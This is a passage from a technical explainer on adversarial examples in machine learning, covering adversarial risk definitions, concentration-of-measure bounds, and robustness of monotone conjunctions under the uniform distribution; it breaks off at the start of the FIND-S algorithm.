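# Whether small input perturbations inevitably increase a classifier's error

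## The question and the terms needed to state it

In machine learning, a classifier is a rule that assigns a label to each input, such as the name of the animal in a photograph or "spam" for an email. Computers usually learn such rules from labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, call the alterations "small but intentionally worst-case". They can be so faint that the original and altered photographs look identical to a person, even though the classifier labels them as different animals.

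*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the problem to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter while leaving it readable. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that they could fool every image network they studied, on every sample they tried. Their experiments on handwritten digits show that the size of a change explains little of its effect on accuracy. Adversarial distortions with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, reduced the targeted networks' accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51%, even though it made the digits hardly readable.

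Researchers then proposed defences, and other researchers broke them. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) list many such failures in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, and these failures led them to ask the question in the title. The practical problem is still open. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge that neural networks are far less robust than human vision. One standard network in their tests labels 94.78% of small colour images correctly, but 0% when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range.

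Classifiers may remain vulnerable to small input perturbations because nobody has found the right defence yet, or because no such defence exists. To find out which, theorists simplify the problem by fixing a probability distribution over inputs, a metric (a rule for measuring the distance between two inputs) and a budget (the largest distance an adversary may move an input). They then ask whether every classifier that makes some mistakes must make more under attack, and how many more.

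The word "every" makes this a harder question than most of those in the literature. For example, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that a convolutional network (the usual design for images) with random weights very probably changes its answer after one small, well-aimed step away from the input. That result may not hold for a trained network or a different design, but a bound that covers every classifier would apply to both. Under such a bound, better architecture or more data can help only by reducing the mistakes that the classifier makes before any attack.

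### From errors to growing sets

Write $h$ for the hypothesis, which is the learned classifier, and $c$ for the concept, the function that gives every input its true label. Inputs $x$ come from a distribution $\mu$. The risk of $h$ is the probability that $h(x) \neq c(x)$. The error region is the set of all inputs on which the two disagree,

$$E = \{x : h(x) \neq c(x)\},$$

so the risk is simply $\mu(E)$, the probability that a random input lands in $E$. The region contains every such input, whether or not a test ever turns it up. A hypothesis with a spotless test record may still have one.

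The adversary sees $x$ and may replace it with any $x'$ at distance at most $b$. Where inputs are strings of $n$ bits, the distance is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ, and the budget, now written $r$, is the number of bits the adversary may flip. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, count the attack as a success when $x'$ lies in the error region, that is, when $h(x') \neq c(x')$. The hypothesis must be wrong about the altered input, by that input's own true label. (Other papers use other tests of success.) The adversarial risk is the probability that a random input has such an $x'$ within reach:

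$$\text{AdvRisk}_b(h,c) = \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big[\,h(x') \neq c(x') \text{ for some } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le b\,\big].$$

When the perturbation budget is zero, this is the ordinary risk. The definition requires only that a suitable $x'$ exist, not that an attacker with limited computing time could find it.

Now take the error region and add to it every point within distance $b$. The result is the $b$-expansion of $E$, written $E_b$. An input can reach $E$ within the budget exactly when it already lies in $E_b$, and therefore

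$$\text{AdvRisk}_b(h,c) = \mu(E_b).$$

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, build this equality into their definition for general metrics. (On a continuous space a point may come as near as one likes to distance $b$ from $E$ without attaining it; they count such a point as part of the expansion.)

The equality turns a question about learning into one about geometry. Any measurable set can be an error region, because for any concept, a hypothesis can give a different label on exactly that set. Finding the smallest increase in error that perturbations of size up to $b$ can cause for a hypothesis with risk 1% therefore amounts to finding how little a set of measure 1% can grow when expanded by $b$. Mathematicians studied such growth long before neural networks existed. They call a lower bound on it an isoperimetric inequality, after the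 classical fact that the sphere has the least area of all closed surfaces enclosing a given volume.

Adversarial risk fixes the budget and measures the damage. Robustness turns this round and measures how far, on average, the adversary must move an input to succeed. If $D$ is the distance from a random input to $E$, robustness is the expected value of $D$, so a low figure means a fragile hypothesis. The two quantities carry much the same information. On bit strings $D$ is a whole number, and an input at distance 3 lies outside the expansion at budgets 0, 1 and 2. Counting the budgets at which each input is still out of reach therefore recovers its distance, and averaging over inputs gives

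$$\text{Rob}(h,c) = \sum_{r \ge 0} \Pr[D > r] = \sum_{r \ge 0} \big(1 - \text{AdvRisk}_r(h,c)\big).$$

For a continuous metric, the sum becomes an integral over budgets. A lower bound on adversarial risk at every budget therefore gives an upper bound on robustness.

### The cube with three bits

The uniform distribution gives each of the eight three-bit strings a probability of 1/8. Suppose the concept outputs 1 exactly when the first two bits are 1, and the hypothesis outputs 1 exactly when all three are. They disagree only on 110, so the error region is that single string and the risk is 1/8.

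| Budget $r$ | Strings that join the expansion | Adversarial risk | One minus adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 1/8 | 7/8 |
| 1 | 010, 100, 111 | 4/8 | 4/8 |
| 2 | 000, 011, 101 | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 001 | 1 | 0 |

Allowing one flip raises the error from 1/8 to 1/2. The last column adds up to 12/8, so robustness is 1.5 flips. Averaging the distances gives the same figure. One string is at distance 0, three are at distance 1, three are at distance 2 and one is at distance 3, so the average is $(0 + 3 + 6 + 3)/8 = 1.5$.

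The shape of the error region matters as well as its size. Suppose the hypothesis errs on two strings, so its risk is 1/4. If they are the neighbours 110 and 111, the one-flip expansion contains six of the eight strings and adversarial risk is 3/4. If they are the opposite corners 110 and 001, the expansion contains all eight and adversarial risk is 1. A hypothesis does best against this adversary when its errors are close together, so a bound for every hypothesis must hold even for the most compact arrangement.

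If the hypothesis is identical to the concept, the error region is empty and stays empty when expanded, so adversarial risk is zero at every budget. Every term of the sum then equals 1, so the sum diverges and robustness is infinite, the value Diochnos and colleagues assign to this case. Under this definition, the question therefore concerns only imperfect hypotheses.

### What "inevitable" might mean

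Claims that adversarial examples are inevitable often run together three different things.

One version of the claim is that small perturbations always increase the error by some amount. This is true on the Boolean cube, the set of all $n$-bit strings with the uniform distribution, whenever the error region is neither empty nor the whole cube, because some string outside the region is then one bit flip away from it. It can be false for other distributions. For example, if the inputs form two clusters farther apart than the perturbation budget, and the classifier is wrong on all of one cluster and none of the other, perturbations don't increase the error. Localised distributions, which put nearly all their mass in a set of exponentially small volume, don't meet the assumptions of the known theorems, as *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains.

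A much stronger claim is that the error rises to near 1. Consider a hypothesis that errs on just one string of 100 bits. Allowing the adversary a single flip multiplies the error by 101, but the result is still below $10^{-28}$. Bringing the adversarial risk to one half takes 50 flips. Fewer flips are needed when the starting risk is higher. For strings of $n$ bits and an initial risk of 1%, a number of flips proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ is enough. Mahloujifar and colleagues give separate budgets for passing one half and for approaching 1. The distinction matters because, with two labels, a classifier that is wrong half the time does no better than random guessing.

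In a space of finite diameter, a large enough budget always lets an adversary move an input to a mistake, so a theorem about small perturbations needs a standard for what counts as small. In the three-bit example, a budget of two flips gives an adversarial risk of 7/8, but two flips change most of the string. The choice of metric also affects the conclusion. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a point in a cube with 150,528 dimensions, whose Euclidean diameter is about 388. The Euclidean budget of 10 that Shafahi and colleagues use in their illustrations is less than 3% of that. If distance is instead the largest change to any single pixel, no two images are more than 1 apart. At budgets below 1, the general bound of Shafahi and colleagues then becomes vacuous in high dimension, though they can partly recover it when some class occupies a very small share of the cube.

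### The theorems of 2018

Within a year, several groups proved bounds that hold for every classifier, each on a different idealised distribution. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied the task of telling which of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, a point lies on. They trained a network in 500 dimensions on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million more. But when they searched along the inner sphere from random points, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

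Their theorem explains this. If a model has accuracy $p$ of at least one half on the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to its nearest error is at most of order $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The most compact error region is a cap around a pole, and in high dimension even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, where most of the surface lies. In 500 dimensions, the average distance for a 1% error rate is about 0.10 by their approximation. Doubling this distance would require an error rate below two in a million.

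Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a smooth function turns a random Gaussian vector of dimension $d$ into each image. If that function stretches distances by a factor of at most $L$, and no class takes up more than half of the distribution, a perturbation of length $2L$ changes the prediction on more than 80% of inputs. They compare this with the length of a typical input, which is at least $\sqrt{d-1}$ after rescaling. With $L = 1$ and $d = 10{,}000$, the perturbation has length 2 and a typical input has length roughly 100. Diochnos and colleagues then studied uniformly random bit strings, and Mahloujifar and colleagues showed that one property of the underlying spaces, concentration of measure, yields bounds of this type for all three settings.

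None of these distributions is a distribution of photographs. Diochnos and colleagues state that no bound proved up to then covered images or voices. Gilmer and colleagues add that a similar theorem for real data would not make robustness impossible, but would mean that it requires fewer errors on ordinary inputs. Eight years later, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly describes the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

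The theorems also define a successful attack differently. The results for spheres and bit strings concern perturbations that move an input into the error region, so they require the classifier to have some initial risk. Fawzi and colleagues count any change in the classifier's output, so their bound applies even to a classifier that makes no mistakes.

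## Three ways to define a successful perturbation

An adversary changes $x$ into $x'$, and the classifier outputs $h(x')$. Whether the attack has succeeded depends on what $h(x')$ is compared with. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that researchers have no agreed definition. Diochnos and colleagues sort the definitions in use into three types.

The error-region definition is the one used so far. Under this definition, the attack succeeds when $h(x') \neq c(x')$, meaning the classifier's answer on the altered input differs from that input's true label.

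The prediction-change definition compares it with $h(x)$, the classifier's own answer before the attack. Szegedy and colleagues and Fawzi and colleagues both work this way, and the true labels play no part:

$$\text{AdvRisk}^{\text{PC}}_b(h) = \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big[\,h(x') \neq h(x) \text{ for some } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le b\,\big].$$

The corrupted-instance definition compares it with $c(x)$, the true label of the original input. Here $x'$ is a damaged copy of $x$, and the classifier's job is to recover the label that $x$ had before the damage:

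$$\text{AdvRisk}^{\text{CI}}_b(h,c) = \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big[\,h(x') \neq c(x) \text{ for some } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le b\,\big].$$

Most methods for training robust classifiers try to minimise a version of this last quantity, as Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) point out in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*.

In learning theory, *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls the error-region version "exact in the ball", because a robust $h$ must equal $c$ at every point within the budget of $x$. It calls the corrupted-instance version "constant in the ball", because a robust $h$ must give the single label $c(x)$ at all those points.

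The three definitions give different answers even in the earlier three-bit example. The concept is true when the first two bits are 1, and the hypothesis is true when all three are, so the only error is on 110. The table shows, for five single-bit flips, whether each $x'$ counts as a success under each definition.

| Flip | $h$ before and after | $c$ before and after | Error region | Prediction change | Corrupted instance |
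|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 to 110 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 101 to 111 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | no | yes | yes |
| 100 to 110 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | yes | no | no |
| 110 to 111 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | no | yes | no |
| 110 to 010 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | no | no | yes |

Only the flip from 111 to 110 is an adversarial example under all three definitions. When 101 becomes 111, the true label changes and the hypothesis's prediction correctly changes with it. When 100 becomes 110, the true label changes but the prediction does not. The flip from 110 to 111 corrects a mistake, yet it counts as a success under prediction change. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) questions the usual definition for this reason, suggesting that if the original input is misclassified and its neighbour is classified correctly, the original may be the "adversarial" point.

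With one flip, the adversary can succeed on four of the eight strings under each definition. These are 010, 100, 110 and 111 under the error-region definition, and 011, 101, 110 and 111 under the other two. For longer conjunctions, the number of strings can also differ between definitions.

### When the definitions agree

If $h$ is correct on the original input, then $h(x) = c(x)$, so prediction change and corrupted instance compare $h(x')$ with the same label and therefore agree. If every $x'$ within the budget has the same true label as $x$, then $c(x') = c(x)$, so corrupted instance agrees with error region. Diochnos and colleagues call these assumptions "initial correctness" and "truth proximity". If both hold, all three definitions coincide.

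The three risks stay close if the assumptions fail on only a few inputs. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance risks can differ only through inputs that $h$ misclassifies before any perturbation, so the gap between them is at most the ordinary risk. The gap between the corrupted-instance and error-region risks is at most the probability that a random input lies within the perturbation budget of a point with a different true label. Both quantities should be small for an accurate image classifier and a faint perturbation, which is why *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* treats the three definitions as nearly equivalent in practice.

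Truth proximity can fail for random bit strings, however. Let the concept be a majority vote over 10,000 bits, which outputs 1 when more than half of them are 1. The number of 1s in a random string has mean 5,000 and standard deviation 50, so about 95% of strings lie within 100 flips of a change in the true label. The theorems for bit strings concern budgets on the scale of $\sqrt{n}$, which is 100 flips here. At that scale truth proximity fails for almost every input, and a bound proved under one definition need not hold under another.

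### What each definition implies for a perfect hypothesis

If $h = c$, the error-region risk is zero. The other two definitions become identical, and both measure how often a perturbation within the budget can change the true label. Parity, for example, outputs 1 when the number of 1s in a string is odd, so flipping any single bit changes the output. Gourdeau and colleagues observe that a hypothesis that computes parity perfectly therefore has a corrupted-instance risk of 1 at any budget of at least one flip.

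A hypothesis that ignores its input can then look better than the ground truth. The next table gives the adversarial risks of two hypotheses at a budget of one flip, using the same three-bit concept as before.

| Hypothesis | Ordinary risk | Error region | Prediction change | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the concept | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Always outputs 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

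The thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) proves that this is not limited to small cases. For any monotone conjunction of $k$ bits under the uniform distribution, the concept has corrupted-instance risk $(k+1)/2^k$ when the adversary can flip one bit, while the constant 0 has risk $1/2^k$. Once the budget is large enough to reach the whole cube, the hypothesis with the lowest corrupted-instance risk is always a constant. Under the error-region definition, the concept has the lowest risk at every budget.

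The corrupted-instance definition has a large practical advantage, even though this seems to favour the error region. A tester needs only the label of $x$, which the test set supplies, and the classifier's answers on nearby inputs. Measuring error-region risk requires the true label of every altered input the adversary might choose, and those inputs are unlabelled. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) adopts the corrupted-instance definition after noting this difficulty. Diochnos and colleagues accept that the other definitions may serve as approximations when the true label of $x'$ is unavailable, but they object to treating the approximation as the definition.

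### The dispute over changed true labels

The main objection to the error-region definition is that it counts flips like the one from 100 to 110, which change the true label but not the hypothesis's output. Such cases can account for the entire increase in error. Suppose a concept outputs 1 on just 1% of all $n$-bit strings and a hypothesis always outputs 0. The risk is 1%, and a number of flips proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ raises the error-region risk to one half. Since no perturbation can change the hypothesis's output, every additional success comes from turning a string whose true label is 0 into one whose true label is 1.

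For example, the adversary has altered a photograph of a cat until it really shows a dog, and the classifier still answers "cat". People who worry about adversarial examples usually have in mind an altered photograph that still looks like a cat. Suggala and colleagues argue that a perturbation that changes the true label should not count as adversarial, and that a classifier should not be penalised for not keeping the old label.

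Suggala and colleagues' own definition combines requirements from the others. It takes the true labels from a reference classifier $c$, such as human vision. A perturbation is adversarial if $h$ classifies $x$ correctly, $c$ gives $x$ and $x'$ the same label, and $h$ misclassifies $x'$. Diochnos and colleagues describe this as a hybrid in which $h(x')$ must differ from both $c(x)$ and $c(x')$. With two labels, that condition forces $c(x)$ and $c(x')$ to be equal. With three or more, it is weaker than Suggala and colleagues' definition. If a perturbation turns a cat into a dog and $h$ outputs "truck", the output differs from both true labels even though the true label has changed.

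Suggala and colleagues also exclude inputs that $h$ gets wrong before any attack, since those are ordinary errors. Their adversarial risk therefore adds to the ordinary risk. In the three-bit example with one flip, only 111 qualifies, so the total error rises from 1/8 to 1/4, not 1/2.

The hybrid removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness. Suggala and colleagues allow labels to be partly random and use a Bayes optimal classifier, one with the lowest achievable risk, as the reference. They prove that any classifier that minimises the ordinary risk plus any multiple of the hybrid risk, over all measurable classifiers, is Bayes optimal. If label-changing perturbations also count, the result requires a margin condition, which is that almost no input lies within the perturbation budget of a point with a different optimal label. In their example, points lie in two squares, each one unit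 from the line that separates them, and a point's label matches its square 70% of the time. Training a linear classifier against perturbations of size up to 1 left its risk at the optimal 0.3. With larger perturbations and enough weight on robustness, the risk rose above 0.3.

The hypothesis that always outputs 0 has a hybrid risk of zero at every budget, whatever the concept. No theorem can therefore show that every classifier with a 1% error rate on random bit strings becomes much worse under attack by the hybrid definition. The bounds for the error region depend on counting inputs whose true label the adversary has changed.

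Defenders of the error-region definition answer that the classifier still gets $x'$ wrong. Goodfellow (2018), who says he coined the term "adversarial example", writes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that he wants it to mean a departure from correct behaviour, whether or not the change is small or imperceptible. Gourdeau and colleagues also prefer the error region, because they want the adversary's power to come from making $h$ and $c$ disagree. In spam filtering, for example, a spammer who adds an advertisement to an innocent message changes its true label, and succeeds if the filter still lets it through.

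Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this kind of failure occurs in real classifiers. They call an image an invariance-based adversarial example when its correct label changes but the prediction does not. In one of their images, altering 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. They also attacked a digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, it would keep giving the original, correct label as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 of its range. Within that limit, they made images that people read as different digits. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 60% of the images made by an automated procedure and 12% of those made by hand. The guarantee held throughout and caused the errors, because it required the classifier to keep answering "3"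 after the image had become a 5.

This evidence counts against the corrupted-instance definition more than it counts for the error-region definition. It shows that a classifier can score well on robust accuracy by keeping its prediction even when a perturbation changes the true label. Robust accuracy is the usual test and the figure that public leaderboards report, and it equals one minus the corrupted-instance risk. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, describe it as a measure of "stability rather than correctness". If some perturbation within the budget turns a picture of a rose hip into something else, they argue, any classifier that is stable over the whole budget must still answer "rose hip" there and be wrong. They nonetheless agree with Suggala and colleagues that a perturbation should be called adversarial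 only if the true label stays the same, as does the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024).

A better metric could end the dispute if it made every label-preserving change smaller than every label-changing one, because a suitable budget for each input would then admit only label-preserving changes. Tramèr and colleagues show that finding such a metric is as hard as the classification problem itself. With one, a program could classify every input correctly by storing a single labelled example of each class and giving each new input the label of the nearest example.

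### Letting the budget depend on the input

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, attribute the problem to the fixed budget. They consider two equally likely inputs with opposite labels, closer together than the budget. The perfect classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of 1, because each input can be perturbed into the other. A constant classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of 1/2, the lowest possible. No learning method can approach the optimum for both ordinary and corrupted-instance risk in this example, however much data it has, because the two optimal classifiers disagree on half of the distribution.

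A smaller budget can reduce the disagreement between the two kinds of optimal classifier. Chowdhury and Urner prove that the two disagree on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs if labels are deterministic and at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs lies within the budget's distance of the true boundary. But a single budget may not suit every part of the space, as they show with four points in the plane. On the left, (−1, 0.9) and (−1, 1.1) have opposite labels and are 0.2 apart. On the right, (1, 0.9) and (1, 2) have opposite labels and are 1.1 apart. The left pair limits the budget to 0.1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 stays at least 0.1 from every point, but it passes needlessly close to the lower point on the right.

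They propose to let the distribution set the budget at each input. Let $B^*(x)$ be the largest ball around $x$ on which a Bayes optimal classifier gives a single label, and let $B^h(x)$ be the largest such ball for $h$. (Where there are no data, they give the optimal classifier the label of the nearer class.) An input $x$ with label $y$ then counts against $h$ if

$$h(x) \neq y \quad \text{or} \quad B^*(x) \not\subseteq B^h(x).$$

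The classifier must label $x$ correctly and keep the same answer at least as far from $x$ as the optimal classifier does. Beyond that distance, it may change its answer. The optimal classifier always meets the stability requirement, so its adaptive risk equals its ordinary risk.

The learner doesn't know $B^*(x)$, so Chowdhury and Urner estimate it from the training data. For each training point, they find the distance to the nearest point with a different label and require $h$ to be constant on a ball whose radius is a fixed fraction of that distance. If the fraction is one half, balls with different labels cannot overlap. In the four-point example, the radii are then 0.1 on the left and 0.55 on the right. They also prove that if labels are deterministic and random points from these balls are added to the training data, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point still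 reaches arbitrarily low risk as the data grow.

An adaptive budget also affects whether perturbations inevitably increase error. For parity on random bits, every neighbour of a string has the opposite label, so the ball around each string contains only the string itself, and the adaptive risk equals the ordinary risk. Photographs pose a different difficulty because the distance at which the label changes depends heavily on the direction of the perturbation. Muthukumar and colleagues show an image of a rose hip that stays recognisable under noise and blur that alter some pixel by 240/255 of its range, while another change of the same size turns it into a different class. Any ball large enough to include the harmless changes also includes the harmful one. They therefore measure a perturbation by how far it moves the image towards training examples of other classes.

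## Monotone conjunctions under the uniform distribution

A monotone conjunction outputs 1 exactly when every bit in a chosen list is 1, and it ignores all other bits. Diochnos and colleagues used this family to find out whether the choice of definition matters for hypotheses that real algorithms learn. Conjunctions suit this purpose because, on uniformly random bit strings, one can calculate the risk, the distance to the nearest error and the robustness by simple counting.

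### Where two conjunctions disagree

Let the concept $c$ and the hypothesis $h$ be monotone conjunctions, and call the bits on their lists variables. Suppose $m$ shared variables appear in both, $u$ undiscovered variables appear only in $c$, and $w$ wrong variables appear only in $h$. The concept then has $|c| = m + u$ variables and the hypothesis has $|h| = m + w$.

Each bit is 1 with probability one half, so $c$ outputs 1 with probability $2^{-m-u}$ and $h$ with probability $2^{-m-w}$. Both output 1 with probability $2^{-m-u-w}$. To get the probability that exactly one of them outputs 1, add the first two figures and subtract the third twice:

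$$\mu = 2^{-m-u} + 2^{-m-w} - 2\cdot 2^{-m-u-w} = (2^w + 2^u - 2)\cdot 2^{-m-u-w}.$$

In the three-bit example, $m = 2$, $u = 0$ and $w = 1$, which gives the risk of 1/8 found earlier. If $u$ and $w$ are both zero, the two conjunctions are identical and the risk is zero.

The length of the shorter conjunction largely determines the risk. If it has $s = \min(|h|, |c|)$ variables, each conjunction outputs 1 with probability at most $2^{-s}$, so the risk is at most $2^{1-s}$. Two long conjunctions both output 0 almost always, so they agree on nearly every string even if they share no variables.

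### The distance to the nearest error

A string lies in the error region when all shared variables are 1 and exactly one of the two private groups, the undiscovered or the wrong variables, is all 1s. Suppose a string has $j$ zeros among the shared variables, $\zeta$ among the undiscovered ones and $\xi$ among the wrong ones, and that $u$ and $w$ are both at least 1.

The adversary must change all $j$ shared zeros to 1s, and then has two options. One is to make $c$ output 1 and $h$ output 0. That takes $\zeta$ flips to fill the undiscovered group, plus one more to put a zero in the wrong group if it has none. The other is to make $h$ output 1 and $c$ output 0, which takes $\xi$ flips, plus one if the undiscovered group has no zero. The adversary picks the cheaper option, so the distance is

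$$D = j + \min\big(\zeta + [\xi = 0],\; \xi + [\zeta = 0]\big),$$

where a bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A string with one shared zero, two undiscovered zeros and three wrong zeros is thus three flips from an error. After those flips, $c$ outputs 1 while the three wrong zeros keep $h$ at 0.

If $u = 0$, every variable of the concept also appears in the hypothesis. The two can then disagree only when $c$ outputs 1 and $h$ outputs 0, and the distance is simply $j + [\xi = 0]$. On average half of the $m$ shared bits are zero, and the wrong group has no zero with probability $2^{-w}$, so

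$$\text{Rob}(h,c) = \frac{m}{2} + 2^{-w}.$$

The case $w = 0$ is the same with $u$ in place of $w$. The three-bit example gives $2/2 + 1/2 = 1.5$ flips, as before. Averaging the longer distance formula in the same way gives an expression that covers every pair of different conjunctions:

$$\text{Rob}(h,c) = \frac{m}{2} + \mathbb{E}[\min(\zeta,\xi)] + 2^{-(u+w)}.$$

The middle term is at most $\min(u,w)/2$, because the average of a minimum cannot exceed either average. It is also at least $\min(u,w)/4$. To see this, pair each variable in the smaller private group with one in the larger. Both members of a pair are zero with probability 1/4, and the number of such pairs exceeds neither $\zeta$ nor $\xi$. Robustness therefore lies between $s/4$ and $(s+1)/2$. Diochnos and colleagues prove the looser bounds

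$$\frac{s}{16} \le \text{Rob}(h,c) \le 1 + s.$$

Diochnos and colleagues get a factor of 1/16 because their proof uses only some of the strings they could have counted, namely those with at least one shared zero and one zero in the smaller private group. In both versions, robustness is proportional to the length of the shorter conjunction.

These formulas do not depend on $n$, the number of bits in the string. If the risk is at least 1%, the shorter conjunction can have at most seven variables, since eight would cap the risk at 1/128. Robustness is then at most four flips for any $n$. The bound for every classifier allows a distance that grows with $\sqrt{n}$, so this family is much less robust than that bound allows. Greater robustness is possible only with a very small risk. For the adversary to need ten flips on average, the shorter conjunction must have at least 19 variables, which means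 a risk of at most four in a million.

The attack is also easy to carry out. Diochnos and colleagues point out that any monotone conjunction outputs 1 on the string of all 1s, and that changing a single bit to 0 changes the output exactly when the conjunction includes that bit. An adversary who can query $h$ and $c$ on chosen strings can therefore learn which bits each one includes with $n$ queries to each, and then find the fewest flips that cause an error.

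### How the risk grows with the budget

For adversarial risk, Diochnos and colleagues give lower bounds in four stages, for any $h \neq c$.

For budgets up to half the number of shared variables, rounded down, the risk is at least

$$\mu \sum_{j=0}^{r} \binom{m}{j}.$$

The error region contains only one of the $2^m$ possible patterns of shared bits, the pattern of all 1s. With $r$ flips, the adversary can turn any pattern with at most $r$ zeros into this one, so a single flip already multiplies the risk by at least $m + 1$.

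At larger budgets, the adversary can also fill the smaller private group. If $r = \lfloor m/2 \rfloor + \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is at least 1 and at most half of $\min(u,w)$, the adversarial risk is at least

$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot 2^{-\min(u,w)} \sum_{\zeta=1}^{\gamma} \binom{\min(u,w)}{\zeta}.$$

For budgets beyond that range, up to $s$, the lower bound is 1/8. When both private groups contain variables, this bound comes from multiplying the probabilities of three events, each at least 1/2: a random string has zeros in at most half of the shared variables, it has zeros in at most half of the smaller private group, and it has at least one zero in the larger private group.

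At a budget of $s + 1$, the risk is exactly 1. The extra flip is needed only when one list contains the other. For example, with $u = 0$, a string whose shared bits are all 0 and whose wrong bits are all 1 needs $m$ flips to make $c$ output 1, and one more to make $h$ output 0.

These bounds can fall far below the true risk. The next table compares them with exact values from the distance formula for $m = u = w = 10$, so each conjunction has 20 variables.

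| Budget $r$ | Lower bound | Exact adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0002% | 0.0002% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 15.6% | 74.9% |
| 15 | 12.5% | 99.9% |
| 21 | 100% | 100% |

The bound drops as the budget rises from 10 to 15 only because a different formula applies at 15. Adversarial risk cannot decrease as the budget grows, so the 15.6% lower bound still holds. In this example the robustness is 9.1 flips, close to half the length of either conjunction, while the published bounds place it between 1.25 and 21.

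The same pattern holds for pairs of conjunctions that share no variables. If each conjunction has $l \geq 3$ variables, a budget of $l/2$ raises the adversarial risk to at least 3/4. Gourdeau and colleagues use a weaker version of this result, with roughly 1/2 in place of 3/4, in their lower bound on the amount of data that robust learning requires.

### The same hypotheses under the other definitions

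Under the prediction-change definition, only the hypothesis matters. If $h$ outputs 1, changing any of its variables to 0 changes the output, so one flip is enough. If $h$ outputs 0, the adversary must change every zero on its list to 1. The average number of zeros is $|h|/2$, and the single flip for strings on which $h$ outputs 1 adds $2^{-|h|}$:

$$\text{Rob}^{\text{PC}}(h) = \frac{|h|}{2} + 2^{-|h|}.$$

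The risk at any budget $r \geq 1$ is the probability that the hypothesis's list contains at most $r$ zeros,

$$\text{AdvRisk}^{\text{PC}}_r(h) = 2^{-|h|}\sum_{i=0}^{r}\binom{|h|}{i},$$

and at a budget of zero it is 0.

Under the corrupted-instance definition, the adversary wants $h$ to output something other than the original label $c(x)$. If that label is 1, at most one flip is needed, and none if $h$ is already wrong. If the label is 0, the adversary must fill the whole of the hypothesis's list. Write $B_k(r)$ for the probability that $k$ random bits contain at most $r$ zeros, so that the prediction-change risk above is $B_{|h|}(r)$. For any budget $r \geq 1$, the result that Diochnos and colleagues derive is then equivalent to

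$$\text{AdvRisk}^{\text{CI}}_r(h,c) = B_{|h|}(r) + 2^{-|c|}\,\big(1 - B_w(r)\big).$$

The first term covers all strings with at most $r$ zeros on the hypothesis's list. The second adds the strings whose true label is 1 and whose wrong group has more than $r$ zeros. The hypothesis is wrong on these strings before any flip. When the budget is positive and at least $w$, the second term vanishes and the risk equals the prediction-change risk, which reaches 1 at a budget of $|h|$. The formula does not apply at a budget of zero, where the adversarial risk is the ordinary risk $\mu$.

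Diochnos and colleagues prove that corrupted-instance robustness lies strictly between $|h|/4$ and $|h| + 1/2$. Averaging over the cases above gives the exact value,

$$\text{Rob}^{\text{CI}}(h,c) = \frac{|h|}{2} - \frac{w}{2}\cdot 2^{-|c|} + 2^{-(m+u+w)},$$

which is very close to $|h|/2$ unless the concept is short.

The definitions therefore disagree most when the hypothesis is much longer than the concept. Prediction change gives a robustness of about half the hypothesis's length, however short the concept is, and corrupted instance gives nearly the same figure unless the concept has only a few variables. Error-region robustness depends on the length of the hypothesis or the concept, whichever is shorter. Whether the hypothesis is much longer than the concept in practice depends on the learning algorithm, and Diochnos and colleagues tested two that behave very differently.

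### FIND-S

FIND-S starts from the strictest possible hypothesis and relaxes it only when an example forces it to. Mitchell, in the lecture slides for his textbook *Machine Learning*, presents it for hypotheses such as "sunny, with a strong wind", where each attribute carries a constraint or none. Diochnos and colleagues trace the idea back at least to a 1957 book on human thinking. For monotone conjunctions the procedure is short:

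1. Start with the conjunction of all $n$ variables.
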